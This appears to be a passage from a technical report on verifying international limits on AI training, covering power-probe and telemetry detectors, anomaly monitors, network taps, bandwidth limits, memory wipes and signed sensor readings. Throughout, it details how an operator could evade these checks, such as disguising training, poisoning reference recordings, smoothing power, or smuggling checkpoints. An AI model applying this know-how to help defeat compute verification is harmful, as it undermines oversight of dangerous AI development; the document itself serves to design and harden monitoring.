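Two experiments used real accelerators. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled it about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

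The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the step in which the chip changes the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step more than arithmetic does, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has no such step. Accuracy was still 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so the very fast probe was unnecessary. But that rate is far above what an ordinary rack meter records, and fitting a separate probe to each of 10,000 accelerators would be a large installation.

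Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded training under four disguises, which reduced the training speed by 28–69%. In the example hall, this would stretch the forbidden run to 40–94 days. They tested each disguise on a detector that had learned from only the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks only for the optimizer update raised the latter to at least 98%. They measured a single chip and describe the disguises as a starting point for stronger ones.

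*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses the chip's own sensors instead of a probe. The sensors report power, temperature, memory use and six other quantities once a second. The detector, built from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labeled about 3% of the other work as training.

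They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the detector. The original detector missed most of the training under many disguises, and sometimes all of it. After retraining, it recognized every disguise it had seen. It had more trouble with new disguises, especially when their designer had a copy of an earlier detector. In those cases it caught between 43% and 87% of the disguised training. It did better on machines with several accelerators, catching at least 99.6%, because traffic between the chips gives further clues. None of these machines had more than eight accelerators, and the inference tested did not include a busy service with many users.

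A larger problem is that the operator controls the sensor software and could replay yesterday's readings while training today. Rahman and Tajdari state that inspectors would need signed readings, protected monitoring software and a tamper-resistant way to read the sensors. They also found that a meter outside the chip can record signs of disguised training that the accelerator's sensors miss. On a desktop computer metered at the wall socket, some disguises made the ordinary processor work so hard that everything apart from the accelerator drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for normal AI and scientific work.

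### Learning the declared work instead

These detectors do worst on disguises they haven't seen, and an inspectorate can't collect every disguise in advance. Kimpson therefore tested a signature check that learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. To evade it, hidden training has to resemble the declared work closely, which is harder than not looking like training.

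Kimpson recorded decode, prefill and idle time on one H200. Software called an isolation forest divides these recordings with random cuts and counts how many it takes to separate one five-second window from the others. An unusual window needs few cuts and gets a high score. The threshold is the score that only 5% of windows in a separate set of recordings exceed. The running monitor scores a window every second and raises an alarm if three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

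On the test day, episodes of training lasting between five seconds and four minutes alternated with declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. For those that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. A conventional detector trained on the same chip, with examples of training, also detected all 188, but it raised three false alarms during 28 minutes of declared inference, while the signature check raised none.

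The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle time, which is easier to classify. The other 28 minutes produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to six an hour. The goal for the whole hall is one a year. Some windows of hidden training also scored only slightly above the threshold.

An alarm from this monitor means that the computing is undeclared, whether or not it is training. When Kimpson ran undeclared scientific calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. This fits an agreement under which the operator must declare all its computing, but the declaration has to be complete. If an engineer runs a harmless test program without reporting it, inspectors have to investigate.

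### How the reference recording can fail

The monitor uses recordings of declared work as its reference, so its performance depends on their quality. Kimpson damaged the recordings in several ways. In the table, the learning set teaches the software what declared work looks like, and the threshold set fixes the alarm level.

| Fault in the reference | Hidden training | Declared work | Would a test with known training reveal the fault? |
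|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 188 episodes found | One alarm in 8.8 hours | – |
| Both sets contain only decode | Found, among constant alarms | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | No need, the alarms reveal it |
| Learning set contains only decode, threshold set also has idle time | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Yes, the monitor flags only 0.17% of the training |
| 5% of the threshold set is training | Best-hidden run missed completely | Fewer alarms than before | No, the monitor still flags over 99% |
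| 7% of the learning set is training | Ordinary fine-tuning missed, a lighter kind found | Fewer alarms than before | Only if inspectors use the right kind of training |

When the reference is missing some permitted work, the monitor may keep raising alarms at that work, so inspectors can tell that something is wrong. The bottom three faults give inspectors no such warning, because the monitor raises no alarm during permitted or forbidden work.

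Very little training in the threshold set can cause the 5% fault. The threshold is the score that only 5% of the recordings in that set exceed, so if 5% of them are training, the threshold rises into the range of training scores. In Kimpson's experiment, adding 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute threshold set was enough to do this. An operator that briefly ran a forbidden job during the recording could make the monitor unreliable for as long as inspectors used that reference.

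Inspectors can test the monitor by asking the operator to train a small model openly. If no alarm follows, the monitor is broken, but an alarm shows only that the monitor detects that kind of training. Openly run training looks very different from inference and scores far above the threshold, whereas training hidden alongside inference on the same chip scores only just above it. With a slightly raised threshold, the monitor would therefore miss the hidden run and still catch the test. The test has to resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would, so inspectors should mix some of their own training into the hall's normal inference and vary the proportions.

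Inspectors must also make sure the operator isn't training while they record. They could restart the machines with software they have checked, disconnect the network and supply the requests themselves. Baker and colleagues proposed recording on the inspectorate's own hardware instead. Those recordings would have to match the operator's chips, and Kimpson didn't test whether they would. Kimpson compares the problem to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the difficult part is proving that the template came from a real warhead.

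A good reference would also be a lot of work to maintain. Comparisons with a recording of a few minutes from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so inspectors need to record several sessions. All of these tests used one chip running a small model with 168 million parameters. A commercial hall may serve dozens of models and replace some every month, and each new one could need another witnessed recording. The approach therefore suits a hall with a few stable services much better than a cloud provider that rents accelerators to anyone.

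Inspectors could avoid part of this by learning the signature of training rather than of the operator's services. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a similar check that learned only from training runs of Llama models and still recognized training of Qwen, a different model family, on a single accelerator. Such a check could confirm that a declared training run is what the operator claims, but it is less useful against hidden training, which the operator would design to look different.

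### Smoothing the power for the grid

An operator may have a good reason to remove the rhythm from its power draw. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) shows in simulations that steady swings from AI data centers can amplify oscillations across a power grid. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection requirements that would limit such swings. Inspectors may therefore find smoothing equipment in halls where the operator is not hiding anything.

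Smoothing needs surprisingly little stored energy. If computing takes 70% of each one-second cycle and the power then drops by 2.1 megawatts, the average is 0.63 megawatts below the peak. To flatten the load, a battery or capacitor has to supply

0.63 MW × 0.7 s ≈ 0.44 megajoules, or 0.12 kilowatt-hours,

in each cycle and recharge during the exchange. That is about a ten-thousandth of what the hall's backup batteries hold. The equipment has to handle about 1.5 megawatts while recharging, though, and would go through 2.5 million cycles in 29 days, with some wear and energy loss in each. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) still calls the control of such batteries an open challenge, so real systems may leave part of the rhythm behind.

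As with the backup batteries, inspectors can meter on the computing side of the storage. They could also meter the storage itself, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Both are harder when the storage is inside the rack. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a rack power supply that spreads power changes lasting milliseconds over 30 seconds or more. A meter outside such a rack would not record the training's rhythm, so inspectors would need a sensor inside, and would have more instruments to seal and more repairs to supervise.

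Software can also smooth the load, and a meter anywhere outside the chip then records the load after smoothing. The 100-megawatt study describes a program that gives the accelerators extra work during the exchange, which uses extra electricity. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, filling the pauses this way did not hide any runs from the detector, but a well-designed commercial system might do better than their simple version. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some training jobs by a few seconds so that their swings partly cancel. This could hide several small runs from a meter that covers all of them, but the power use of the accelerators in one large synchronous run would still rise and fall together.

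The agreement could require operators to declare smoothing equipment and tell inspectors before switching it on. If an operator says a hall serves customers, the hall's power record should look like inference, with random fluctuations and busy and quiet hours. An unusually flat record would be a reason to ask questions, and a signature check would probably flag it.

### Permitted work with the same rhythm

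Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that involve no training. These included a scientific program that repeats the same calculation, requests that arrive at regular intervals, and a fault-free power controller that switches up and down. Three versions of their detector labeled at least 97% of the records from these loads as training. The meter measures only how power use changes over time, so no software can tell apart two kinds of work that produce the same power record.

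Some of this could also happen in a hall that does only permitted work. A company that tests a finished model on a million stored questions may repeat the same computation in large batches. The A100 in their experiments also had its own slow rhythm, caused by its power-management circuit. Rhythms from separate chips should mostly cancel in a big hall, for the same reason that power swings from inference do, but regular batch work across many servers might not.

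Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of known disturbances and ignore signals at those frequencies. Inspectors could keep a similar list for each hall, but an operator that knew the list could adjust its training to match a listed frequency. Treating the rhythm as a reason to look further is safer. For example, inspectors could ask the operator to stop the declared job and then check whether the rhythm stops too.

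A more basic difficulty is that the example agreement permits training below 10²⁵ operations. A permitted run of 10²⁴ operations on the whole hall takes 2.9 days and has the same power pattern as a forbidden one. Ten of them in a row look much like a single 29-day run. The power record can show that training went on for 29 days, but not whether the operator started a new model every three days or kept improving the same one. Energy measurements don't resolve this either, since Kimpson and colleagues found that they only weakly limit the amount of hidden work. Power monitoring is therefore much more informative in a hall where the operator has declared that no training takes place, and an agreement could require operators to do permitted training in separate halls with closer supervision.

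### Training without a clear rhythm

The detector works only if the accelerators run in step at a frequency it searches, so an operator might avoid it by using fewer, larger iterations. A 29-day run at one iteration a second has 2.5 million iterations. If the operator split the run into 500,000 larger iterations, each would take five seconds, which is 0.2 cycles a second and below the detector's limit of 0.3. Inspectors can search lower frequencies by using longer frames, so the limit is mostly a design choice. Very large batches also waste some computation.

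Asynchronous training is harder to deal with because groups of accelerators continue at their own pace and exchange results without waiting for the slowest, so their power swings need not line up. Kimpson and colleagues excluded it from their main results but simulated one irregular run of this kind, which their three detectors caught in 47%, 59% and 100% of records. A single simulated example is weak evidence about real asynchronous systems, and it doesn't account for the learning efficiency the operator would lose.

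Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model generates many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take up most of the computation. If generation used 80% of a 10²⁵-operation run, the training steps would account for only 2 × 10²⁴ operations. An agreement would have to specify whether generating answers counts toward the limit. If it doesn't, an operator could do most of the computation for improving a model without counting it toward the limit.

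None of the experiments recorded reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from Rahman and Tajdari, who mixed training with up to 20 times as much inference. Their detector caught 87% of the training on average, without prior examples of that disguise. Kimpson's monitor detected every short episode of training within inference. These results suggest that inspectors could recognize the training steps in reinforcement learning if the same accelerators run both training and inference, at least with a probe on each chip. Short, widely spaced steps would be much harder to recognize from a meter on the whole hall.

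Operators can also put the two jobs on separate accelerators. Most of the hall would then do only inference, and its power record would look like inference. The signature check would fail too, unless the model's practice problems put a different load on the chips than customers' questions do. The destination of the answers distinguishes practice from serving customers, because customers' answers leave the building while practice answers go to the training accelerators, which regularly send new parameters back.

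## Metering and tapping the network

Reinforcement learning on separate accelerators may leave little trace in the power record, but it produces traffic on the hall's network. Instruments on the network can record how much data moves between which machines. Some also record enough for inspectors to check later what the data was.

### What each network carries

Manufacturers such as Cisco call traffic between a cluster and outside systems north-south, and traffic within the cluster east-west. The outside links carry customers' requests, the answers and the operator's commands. Inside the hall, a storage network carries datasets and saved models to the accelerators and checkpoints back. A compute network connects the accelerators to each other. Some halls have separate cables and switches for each purpose, and others share them. Halls usually also have a small management network for restarting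 and repairing machines.

Training puts the heaviest load on the compute network. Large runs train many copies of the model at once, and after each iteration the copies exchange gradients, which are the changes each copy proposes to the parameters. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, the gradients come to about 1.3 terabytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that the traffic of each copy is very roughly 100 gigabytes a second if an iteration takes ten seconds.

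Copies that only answer requests don't need to communicate with each other. By the same estimate, a group of 72 accelerators serving this model needs about 1.4 megabytes a second for its text, tens of thousands of times less. Cisco describes a server design in which the network cards for the compute network are optional for pure inference but should provide at least 200 gigabits a second per accelerator for training. An inference hall could therefore do without a fast compute network, but only if each model fits inside one server, which large models don't. DeepSeek spread a single copy over 18 servers to generate answers, and the machines in such a group need fast links among themselves. Training therefore differs from inference mainly in the traffic between groups.

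The example hall's outside links would be fairly busy, carrying about 30 gigabits a second. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calculates that 256 accelerators can produce 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes when sent on its own with the usual packaging, so 256 accelerators would send 0.77 gigabits a second, nearly all of it packaging. The hall has 39 such groups.

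### How long a checkpoint takes to cross

A checkpoint has to contain more than the model. For each parameter, a common training method stores a 2-byte working copy, a more precise 4-byte copy and two 4-byte running averages, 14 bytes in all. The full training state of a trillion-parameter model is therefore

10¹² × 14 bytes = 14 TB, or 1.12 × 10¹⁴ bits.

A link of 100 gigabits a second carries it in about 19 minutes, while a link of one kilobit a second would take about 3,500 years. The table also includes two smaller transfers: one exchange of gradients at 2 bytes per parameter, and a finished model that the operator has compressed to half a byte per parameter.

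| Speed of the link | Full training state, 14 TB | One exchange of gradients, 2 TB | Compressed finished model, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 19 minutes | 3 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 31 hours | 4.4 hours | 67 minutes |
| 8 megabits a second | 162 days | 23 days | 6 days |
| 1 kilobit a second | 3,500 years | 500 years | 130 years |

An ordinary data center link is fast enough for the operator to move a paused run to another building during a short break in an inspection. Slow links make this impractical and also make it hard for separate groups of accelerators to share a run.

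### Counting bytes

A byte meter records how much data crosses a link but not its content, so it reveals little about customers or models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100 accelerators each. Training language models across both servers sent 1–3 gigabytes a second between them. Answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. The researchers chose alarm levels of 1 megabyte a second and 2 gigabytes an hour.

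They then tried to reduce traffic below these levels with DiLoCo, a published training method in which each group works alone and exchanges results only occasionally, in this case every 500 iterations. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still came in bursts of 150–200 megabytes a second, which were easy to detect.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The text model fitted on one server, so little traffic needed to pass between the two servers, and a commercial service would look different. Image generation came close to the alarm level at only one request every two seconds, so the level would have to depend on the hall's workload. Loading a model also sets off the alarm. Reinforcement learning and methods that adjust only a small part of the model may both send much less data between servers, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin left them for later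 work.

Their meter was also software on the operator's own machines, and they call it trivial to spoof. An inspectorate would put its own counter on the cable, in a sealed housing.

Byte meters are least useful on the outside links, where permitted traffic can conceal a lot. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a trillion-parameter model reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes per token, that is 3.3 terabytes of text, or 1.3 megabytes a second if sent over 29 days. By Cankaya's figures, customers' requests to the hall would come to about 70 megabytes a second. The training text would add about 2% to that, which is less than the normal variation in traffic between busy and quiet days.

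### Limiting the links between groups

A bandwidth limit slows training across groups even if no one checks the meter. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a hard limit of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) a second between servers. At that speed, one exchange of gradients for the trillion-parameter model takes 23 days, so a 29-day run would have time for only one. A model with 100 billion parameters could make about 12 exchanges in the same run, and compressing the gradients would allow more.

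But the limit has to leave room for permitted work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 megabytes a second for a group of 72 accelerators, which is above the limit, and loading a 2 TB model at the limit would take 23 days. They propose exceptions for loading models. For example, a server that the inspectorate trusts could check the model before passing it on.

*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the startup Lucid Computing, sets a looser limit. Each group is one rack of 72 newer accelerators, and its outside connection carries 1 gigabit a second in each direction. That is at least twice what Lucid expects the most demanding permitted work to need. At that speed, one exchange of gradients takes 4.4 hours. If the forbidden run has 2.5 million iterations and its groups exchange gradients after every 500, the 5,000 exchanges take about two and a half years. Exchanging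 less often would save time, but the model would probably learn less from each operation.

Lucid adds a router that sends every request to a randomly chosen group. Some training methods split one model across several groups, and each group has to pass its results to a specific other group. With at least 100 groups behind the router, a message has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the right one.

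Lucid estimates that its design would make training at least 350 times as expensive. The estimate comes from an AI-generated appendix, and nobody has built or attacked the system. The estimate is also for a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size Lucid assumes for today's largest. Such a model's training state would fill the fast memory of at least 36 racks. A trillion-parameter model would need 8–16 TB on Lucid's assumptions, and one rack has 13.5 TB, so the model might fit in a single rack and hardly use the limited link. Lucid acknowledges that the design gives weaker guarantees for models smaller than today's largest.

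The operator's main burden is reorganizing its service. Under Lucid's design, the groups may only answer requests. If a request requires searching the web or running a program, a machine outside the group has to do it and return the result as a new request. Lucid expects modest changes for ordinary text services but much more disruption for fine-tuning, debugging and research.

### Recording fingerprints of the traffic

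A network tap can also preserve evidence of what was sent. It splits the traffic into pieces and calculates a hash of each, a fingerprint that is 32 bytes long in the version Cankaya considers. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. At one hash per megabyte, the example hall's outside traffic of about 325 TB a day would produce about 10 GB of hashes a day.

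The operator keeps the original data and a list of which request or file each piece belonged to. Later, inspectors choose hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data onto computers in an isolated room in its own building. These computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the declared work and report whether the results agree. If the operator can't produce the data, it fails the check. If one piece in a thousand came from undeclared work and the rerun always exposed it, about 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such piece.

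*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps of this kind on every wire that carries information into or out of a cluster. How both sides could trust the data from the taps is a separate problem.

Hashes on the storage network could help inspectors tell whether ten permitted training runs in a row were really one long run, which power meters can't show. The operator would declare the starting parameters of each run and save a checkpoint soon afterward. Inspectors could rerun the first iterations and compare the result with the checkpoint that the tap recorded. The comparison has to allow small differences, because the same calculation on AI hardware often gives slightly different results each time.

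Hashing traffic takes more careful design than counting it. Operators don't normally keep message headers, which contain addresses and other delivery information. If the tap hashes the headers too, the operator has to store them to reproduce the hash. Each hashed piece of traffic also has to be hard to guess, since anyone can hash a list of likely short messages and look for matches. Encryption is manageable as long as the operator keeps the keys. Some Nvidia hardware can hide the keys even from the operator, so the parties would have to agree not to use that feature on tapped links.

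### Splitting light and copying copper

Most links longer than a few meters are optical fibers. A passive tap diverts part of the light to a second fiber through a splitter, typically two fibers with their glass cores fused together. The tap needs no power, according to the network company Gigamon, and its monitoring ports only send, so they can't put anything back into the network.

Tapping a fiber takes light from the original link, and modern links can tolerate little loss. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, where 3 decibels means losing half the light. CommScope's *Designing for fiber TAPs* reports that a 10-megabit link from 1982 could lose 12.5 decibels, or 94% of its light, while the 2010 standard for 100 gigabits allowed 1.5 decibels, or 29%. By Cankaya's figures, a splitter that diverts 10% of the light adds up to about 0.76 decibels of loss once installed. The rest of the 1.5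 decibels has to cover losses in the connectors and the fiber itself.

Whether this works depends on the type of fiber. Cankaya calculates that single-mode fiber, which has a very thin core and suits long distances, can spare 5% or 10% of its light. Multimode fiber, a cheaper type common on short links, can spare 5% at most, and only if the cable connects two machines without passing through patch panels. Even then, Cankaya doesn't expect the tap to be practical, because the diverted light is too weak to read and no suitable amplifier exists. Meta also measured its own links and found that some already run close to their limit, so fitting splitters across a whole data center would make some links fail.

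Commercial splitters already exist for 400-gigabit links. In *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, Crook and Carpenter describe the ones made by their employer, Corning. On the fastest new links, which run at 1,600 gigabits a second, reading the splitter's copy of the signal will probably require an amplifier.

Copper cables connect accelerators over distances of up to about 5 meters, mostly inside a rack. Electrical signals at these speeds are harder to split than light. A tap has to receive the signal, reconstruct it electronically and send it on. With current chips, each tap adds a delay of around 60 billionths of a second, which is long for links that accelerators use constantly. The alternative is a network switch that copies some of the data passing through it, but only the switch's manufacturer can add that function. Cankaya expects either approach to be expensive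 and to take at least a year before production could start.

### Where taps go and what they cost

A tap on the outside links has to cover every fiber that leaves the building, including the management network's. There are usually only a few. Inspectors would take the list of fibers from the baseline record and seal the ducts and unused ports so the operator can't add another fiber.

A tap inside the hall records only the traffic on the cables it is attached to. A tap on the cables between racks, for example, misses whatever the accelerators in a single rack send each other. Google's accelerators come in groups that can exceed 9,000, and Cankaya warns that an entire training run for a leading model could take place within one such group without sending any traffic through a tap between groups.

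The estimates below are Cankaya's, converted for the example hall at $12 million per 256 accelerators, or about $470 million in all.

| Position | Share of the data center's cost | Example hall |
|---|---|---|
| Outside links | Under 0.01% | Under $47,000 |
| Storage network | 0.3–0.5% | $1.4–2.3 million |
| Compute network, optical links only | 0.2–1.5% | $0.9–7 million |

The first figure comes from a data center with 200,000 accelerators. Cankaya multiplied the site's expected outside traffic by 100 as a safety margin and estimated that it would still need only about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical modules at $450 each. These parts total $885,000, while the site cost about $9.3 billion. In a more detailed calculation in the same analysis, storage taps come to 0.6–0.75%, about double the figure in the table. All the estimates cover only parts, not installation, guards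 or protection against tampering.

Outside links are slow enough for active taps, which receive the data and send it on again. These taps can also remove signals that an operator might hide in message headers or timing. The delay they add doesn't matter much when a model takes 10–100 milliseconds to produce each token. But a broken tap would cut off the group of accelerators. Cankaya puts the revenue of 256 accelerators at about $100,000 a day, so an operator would want a spare tap.

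Recording everything on the compute network is not feasible, because the links between one group of 256 accelerators and the other groups can carry about 200 trillion bits a second. Cankaya's cheaper proposal puts a splitter on every fiber and uses an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recorder. This samples about 0.01% of the traffic for roughly $25,000 a group. If a hidden run produced 8% of the traffic, 36 random samples would have a 95% chance of including part of it. To recognize it, inspectors would need to be able to check each sample against the declared work.

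Supply would be a problem if many countries adopted sampling at once. The world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to about 15 million H100s, would need around 59,000 optical switches at one per 256 accelerators. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

### What engineers have built

Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has published a technical assessment of network tapping for AI verification. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes it as a comparison of tap technologies that focuses on light loss, reliability and delay. It is still unclear whether passive splitters work on the fastest links under realistic conditions, and Amodo is investigating. The answer matters much more for internal taps than for taps on the outside links, where an active device is affordable anyway.

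Prototypes exist, but nobody has tried a full system on a working data center. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design and another developer, Ulyssean, have built prototypes with physical taps, and that Amodo has limited the bandwidth of individual server trays with programmable network cards. In the summer of 2026, Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* described a pilot, on a rack of H200 accelerators, that combines taps with reruns of the declared work. Amodo has not reported results. A one-rack pilot could show whether the hashes and reruns match in practice, but it would show less about light loss across thousands of fibers.

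Amodo Design has also tested memory wipes, which would directly affect paused runs. Inspectors fill a machine's memory with random data, then require the machine to return randomly chosen parts of it within a short deadline. If it returns the correct data every time, it has no room left for anything else, including a hidden checkpoint. Amodo's *Memory Wipes*, which reports experiments on H200s, estimates that wiping a system with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to fill. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes for each tray of processors.

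Before a wipe, an operator would have to move the 14 TB checkpoint out of the group, past the tap, or lose the run. The wipe would have to include the disks, since the checkpoint could otherwise stay on them. A full wipe every two weeks would take up 7% of the group's working time, so groups without disks would be much easier to check. The inspectors would also have to make sure that the machine wasn't getting its answers from another one nearby.

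### A run that stays inside one group

Taps record only the traffic that crosses them, and a training run needs very little from outside once it has its data. The command to start it might be a few hundred bytes. If the whole run fits inside one group, its gradient exchanges never reach a tap. The protection taps give therefore depends on the size of the groups. The table shows how long a run of 10²⁵ operations would take inside one group.

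| Group | Length of the forbidden run |
|---|---|
| One server with 8 accelerators | 99 years |
| 128 accelerators | 6 years |
| 256 accelerators | 3 years |
| One newer rack of 72 accelerators, at the speed Lucid assumes | 400 days |
| The whole hall | 29 days |

Lucid's speed is probably too high, and at half that speed the run in the newer rack would take 800 days. Groups of 256 accelerators look adequate for the example hall, because a forbidden run would either take three years or have to send traffic through the taps. The hall would need 39 taps, one for every eight racks. Cankaya estimates that the hardware for each would cost under $10,000, so the total would be less than 0.1% of the hall's cost.

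That works for inference, but permitted training also needs fast links between groups. The operator could run that training in a separate part of the hall, where inspectors would have to either sample the compute network or put one perimeter around all the machines.

Newer hardware makes small groups less effective. Nvidia plans racks with 576 accelerators connected by copper, and Cankaya thinks one of these racks could train a model comparable to today's most advanced. The agreement would then have to limit how many accelerators a group may contain, or require the manufacturer's help with tapping copper. Power meters on each rack would also matter more, since they can detect training that happens entirely within one rack.

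Even if a training run finishes inside a group, the operator can't easily move the resulting model out. A byte meter would register a 0.5 TB file, and a tap would record hashes that the operator couldn't explain. If the operator instead used the model inside the group to answer requests, inspectors who reran a sample of those requests on the declared model would get different answers.

An operator could also hide data inside permitted traffic, a little at a time. Cankaya guesses that strict rules on message formats, together with active taps, would reduce this to around 100 bits a second for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Nobody has measured the rate, which Cankaya calls the most important unknown in deciding whether taps on the outside links are enough. At 100 bits a second, the operator would need more than a thousand years to send out the compressed model, but could send in an instruction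 to start a run within a minute or two.

### Radio, sound and other ways out

Computers give off radio waves, sound and heat, and researchers have used all of these to send data slowly from machines with no network connection. In one of the fastest methods Cankaya found, radio signals from a computer's memory carried about a kilobit a second over 3 meters in a laboratory, and about a tenth of that over 7 meters. Sending a model checkpoint at such rates would take thousands of years. Jamming radio frequencies and playing noise inside the hall would slow transmission further, with little disruption if nothing there legitimately uses radio or sound. The inspectorate could also install sensors that raise an alarm if the servers emit unusual signals.

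These low rates apply to equipment that was never meant to transmit. A wireless transmitter hidden in a server might send a gigabit a second and move the checkpoint in 31 hours. Lucid's design therefore has inspectors open the servers at the start to look for undeclared network parts, which they could do while making the baseline record. Metal walls around a group would block most radio signals, and filters on the power cables would stop the operator from sending data over them.

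The fastest unmonitored route is probably a technician carrying a drive. A 14 TB checkpoint fits on one pocket-sized solid-state drive, which a technician could carry to the next group in a minute or two, faster than the 100-gigabit link could transfer it. Inspectors would therefore have to include drives among the parts they count at each repair, and anyone leaving a monitored group would have to be searched.

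## Making the data trustworthy to both sides

Every meter, camera and network tap would spend weeks in a building that the operator controls, so the inspectorate has to ask whether the operator has forged the readings. The operator worries that the devices might record more than they should, because an outside body would install them next to machines that hold the operator's models and customer data.

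Arms control specialists have a word for each concern. Los Alamos researchers MacArthur, Hauck and Thron use "certification" for showing the host of an inspection that the equipment protects the host's sensitive information, and "authentication" for showing the monitoring party that the measurement is genuine. Authentication is the easier place to start because cryptography solves a large part of it.

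### Signing a meter reading

Each of the hall's 626 rack meters has a chip inside its sealed housing that generates two linked numbers: a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a public key, which the inspectorate gives to anyone who wants it. If someone opens the housing, the chip erases its private key, just as the IAEA's cameras and electronic seals erase theirs.

Every second, the meter creates a record containing four power readings, its identification number, the time, the state of its housing and a counter that goes up by one. The chip then uses the private key to calculate a signature, typically 64 bytes long, that depends on every digit in the record. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but producing a valid one requires the private key. If the operator changes 41 kilowatts to 31, or substitutes a meter of its own, the check fails.

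An operator could also save the signed readings from a quiet week and resend them during a forbidden run. The signatures would be genuine, but the counter and the time would be out of date. In case someone has tampered with the clock, the inspectorate can send the meter a random number to include in its next record. This proves the meter signed the record after the number arrived.

Each record contains a hash of the one before it, which exposes deletions. If the operator removes record 5,001, the hash in record 5,002 no longer matches the record before it. The counter alone would reveal that gap, but the hashes also let an inspector who holds today's record check every earlier one against it. Even someone with a stolen key therefore can't replace last month's records without detection.

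The chain can't show that records are missing from its end. If the operator cuts the cable at noon, the records up to noon still fit together. The meter therefore has to report on a fixed schedule, even when nothing has changed, so that the inspectorate notices when the reports stop. Stations in the International Monitoring System, the network that detects nuclear explosions, work in a similar way. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)*, the equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with an intrusion switch, and the station reports the switch's state along with its measurements.

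A complete record takes about 140 bytes, so all 626 meters produce 7.6 GB a day, a tiny fraction of the hall's outside traffic. Old equipment can have this protection too. Herrington's *Data surety demonstrations* describes adding hardware authentication to an existing sensor system and building it into a new one.

Trust in the data also depends on who holds the keys. In a simpler scheme, the meter and the inspectorate share one secret key, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one. The inspectorate could invent a violation, and other countries couldn't tell. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia paper, recommends public keys for treaties with many parties. Even with public keys, the inspectorate could forge records if it kept a copy of the private key when it built the meter. If a second chip, supplied by the operator, also signed each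 record, neither side could produce a valid record alone.

### What a signature cannot prove

A signature protects a reading only from the moment the meter calculates it. If the current transformer is around the wrong cable, or half of the current bypasses it, the meter will still put valid signatures on false readings. The corrupted reference recordings that Kimpson tested would also have valid signatures, because the probe did measure that current, even though the operator was secretly training at the time.

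Inspectors therefore have to test everything in front of the chip. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Authentication Procedures* (2001) lists functional tests with trusted calibration sources, along with reviews of software and documentation, among the ways to establish trust in treaty equipment. In the hall, the 500-kilowatt test heater is the calibration source. If inspectors switch it on at random times, the readings in the signed records from that circuit's meters should rise by the heater's power draw at those times. An operator that fed a meter an artificial signal would have to detect each change and copy it immediately, using equipment hidden in a sealed duct.

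The test-ban network also compares each station's signals with those of the other stations and checks for sudden changes in the background. Both checks also work in the data hall. If someone moved a sensor to another cable, its reading would probably jump, and the rack meters would no longer add up to the total on the distribution meter.

### A message hidden in the signature

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, worked for years on treaty sensors that both sides could trust. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) considers a host and a monitor who are both presumed to be deceitful. He assumes that the sensor itself works and that cheating is possible only by forging, altering or resending its data. Encrypting the messages would make them hard to forge, but a foreign device would then be sending messages from the host's territory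 that the host couldn't read. Signing the messages instead leaves them in plain text, so the host can read them but can't change them without detection.

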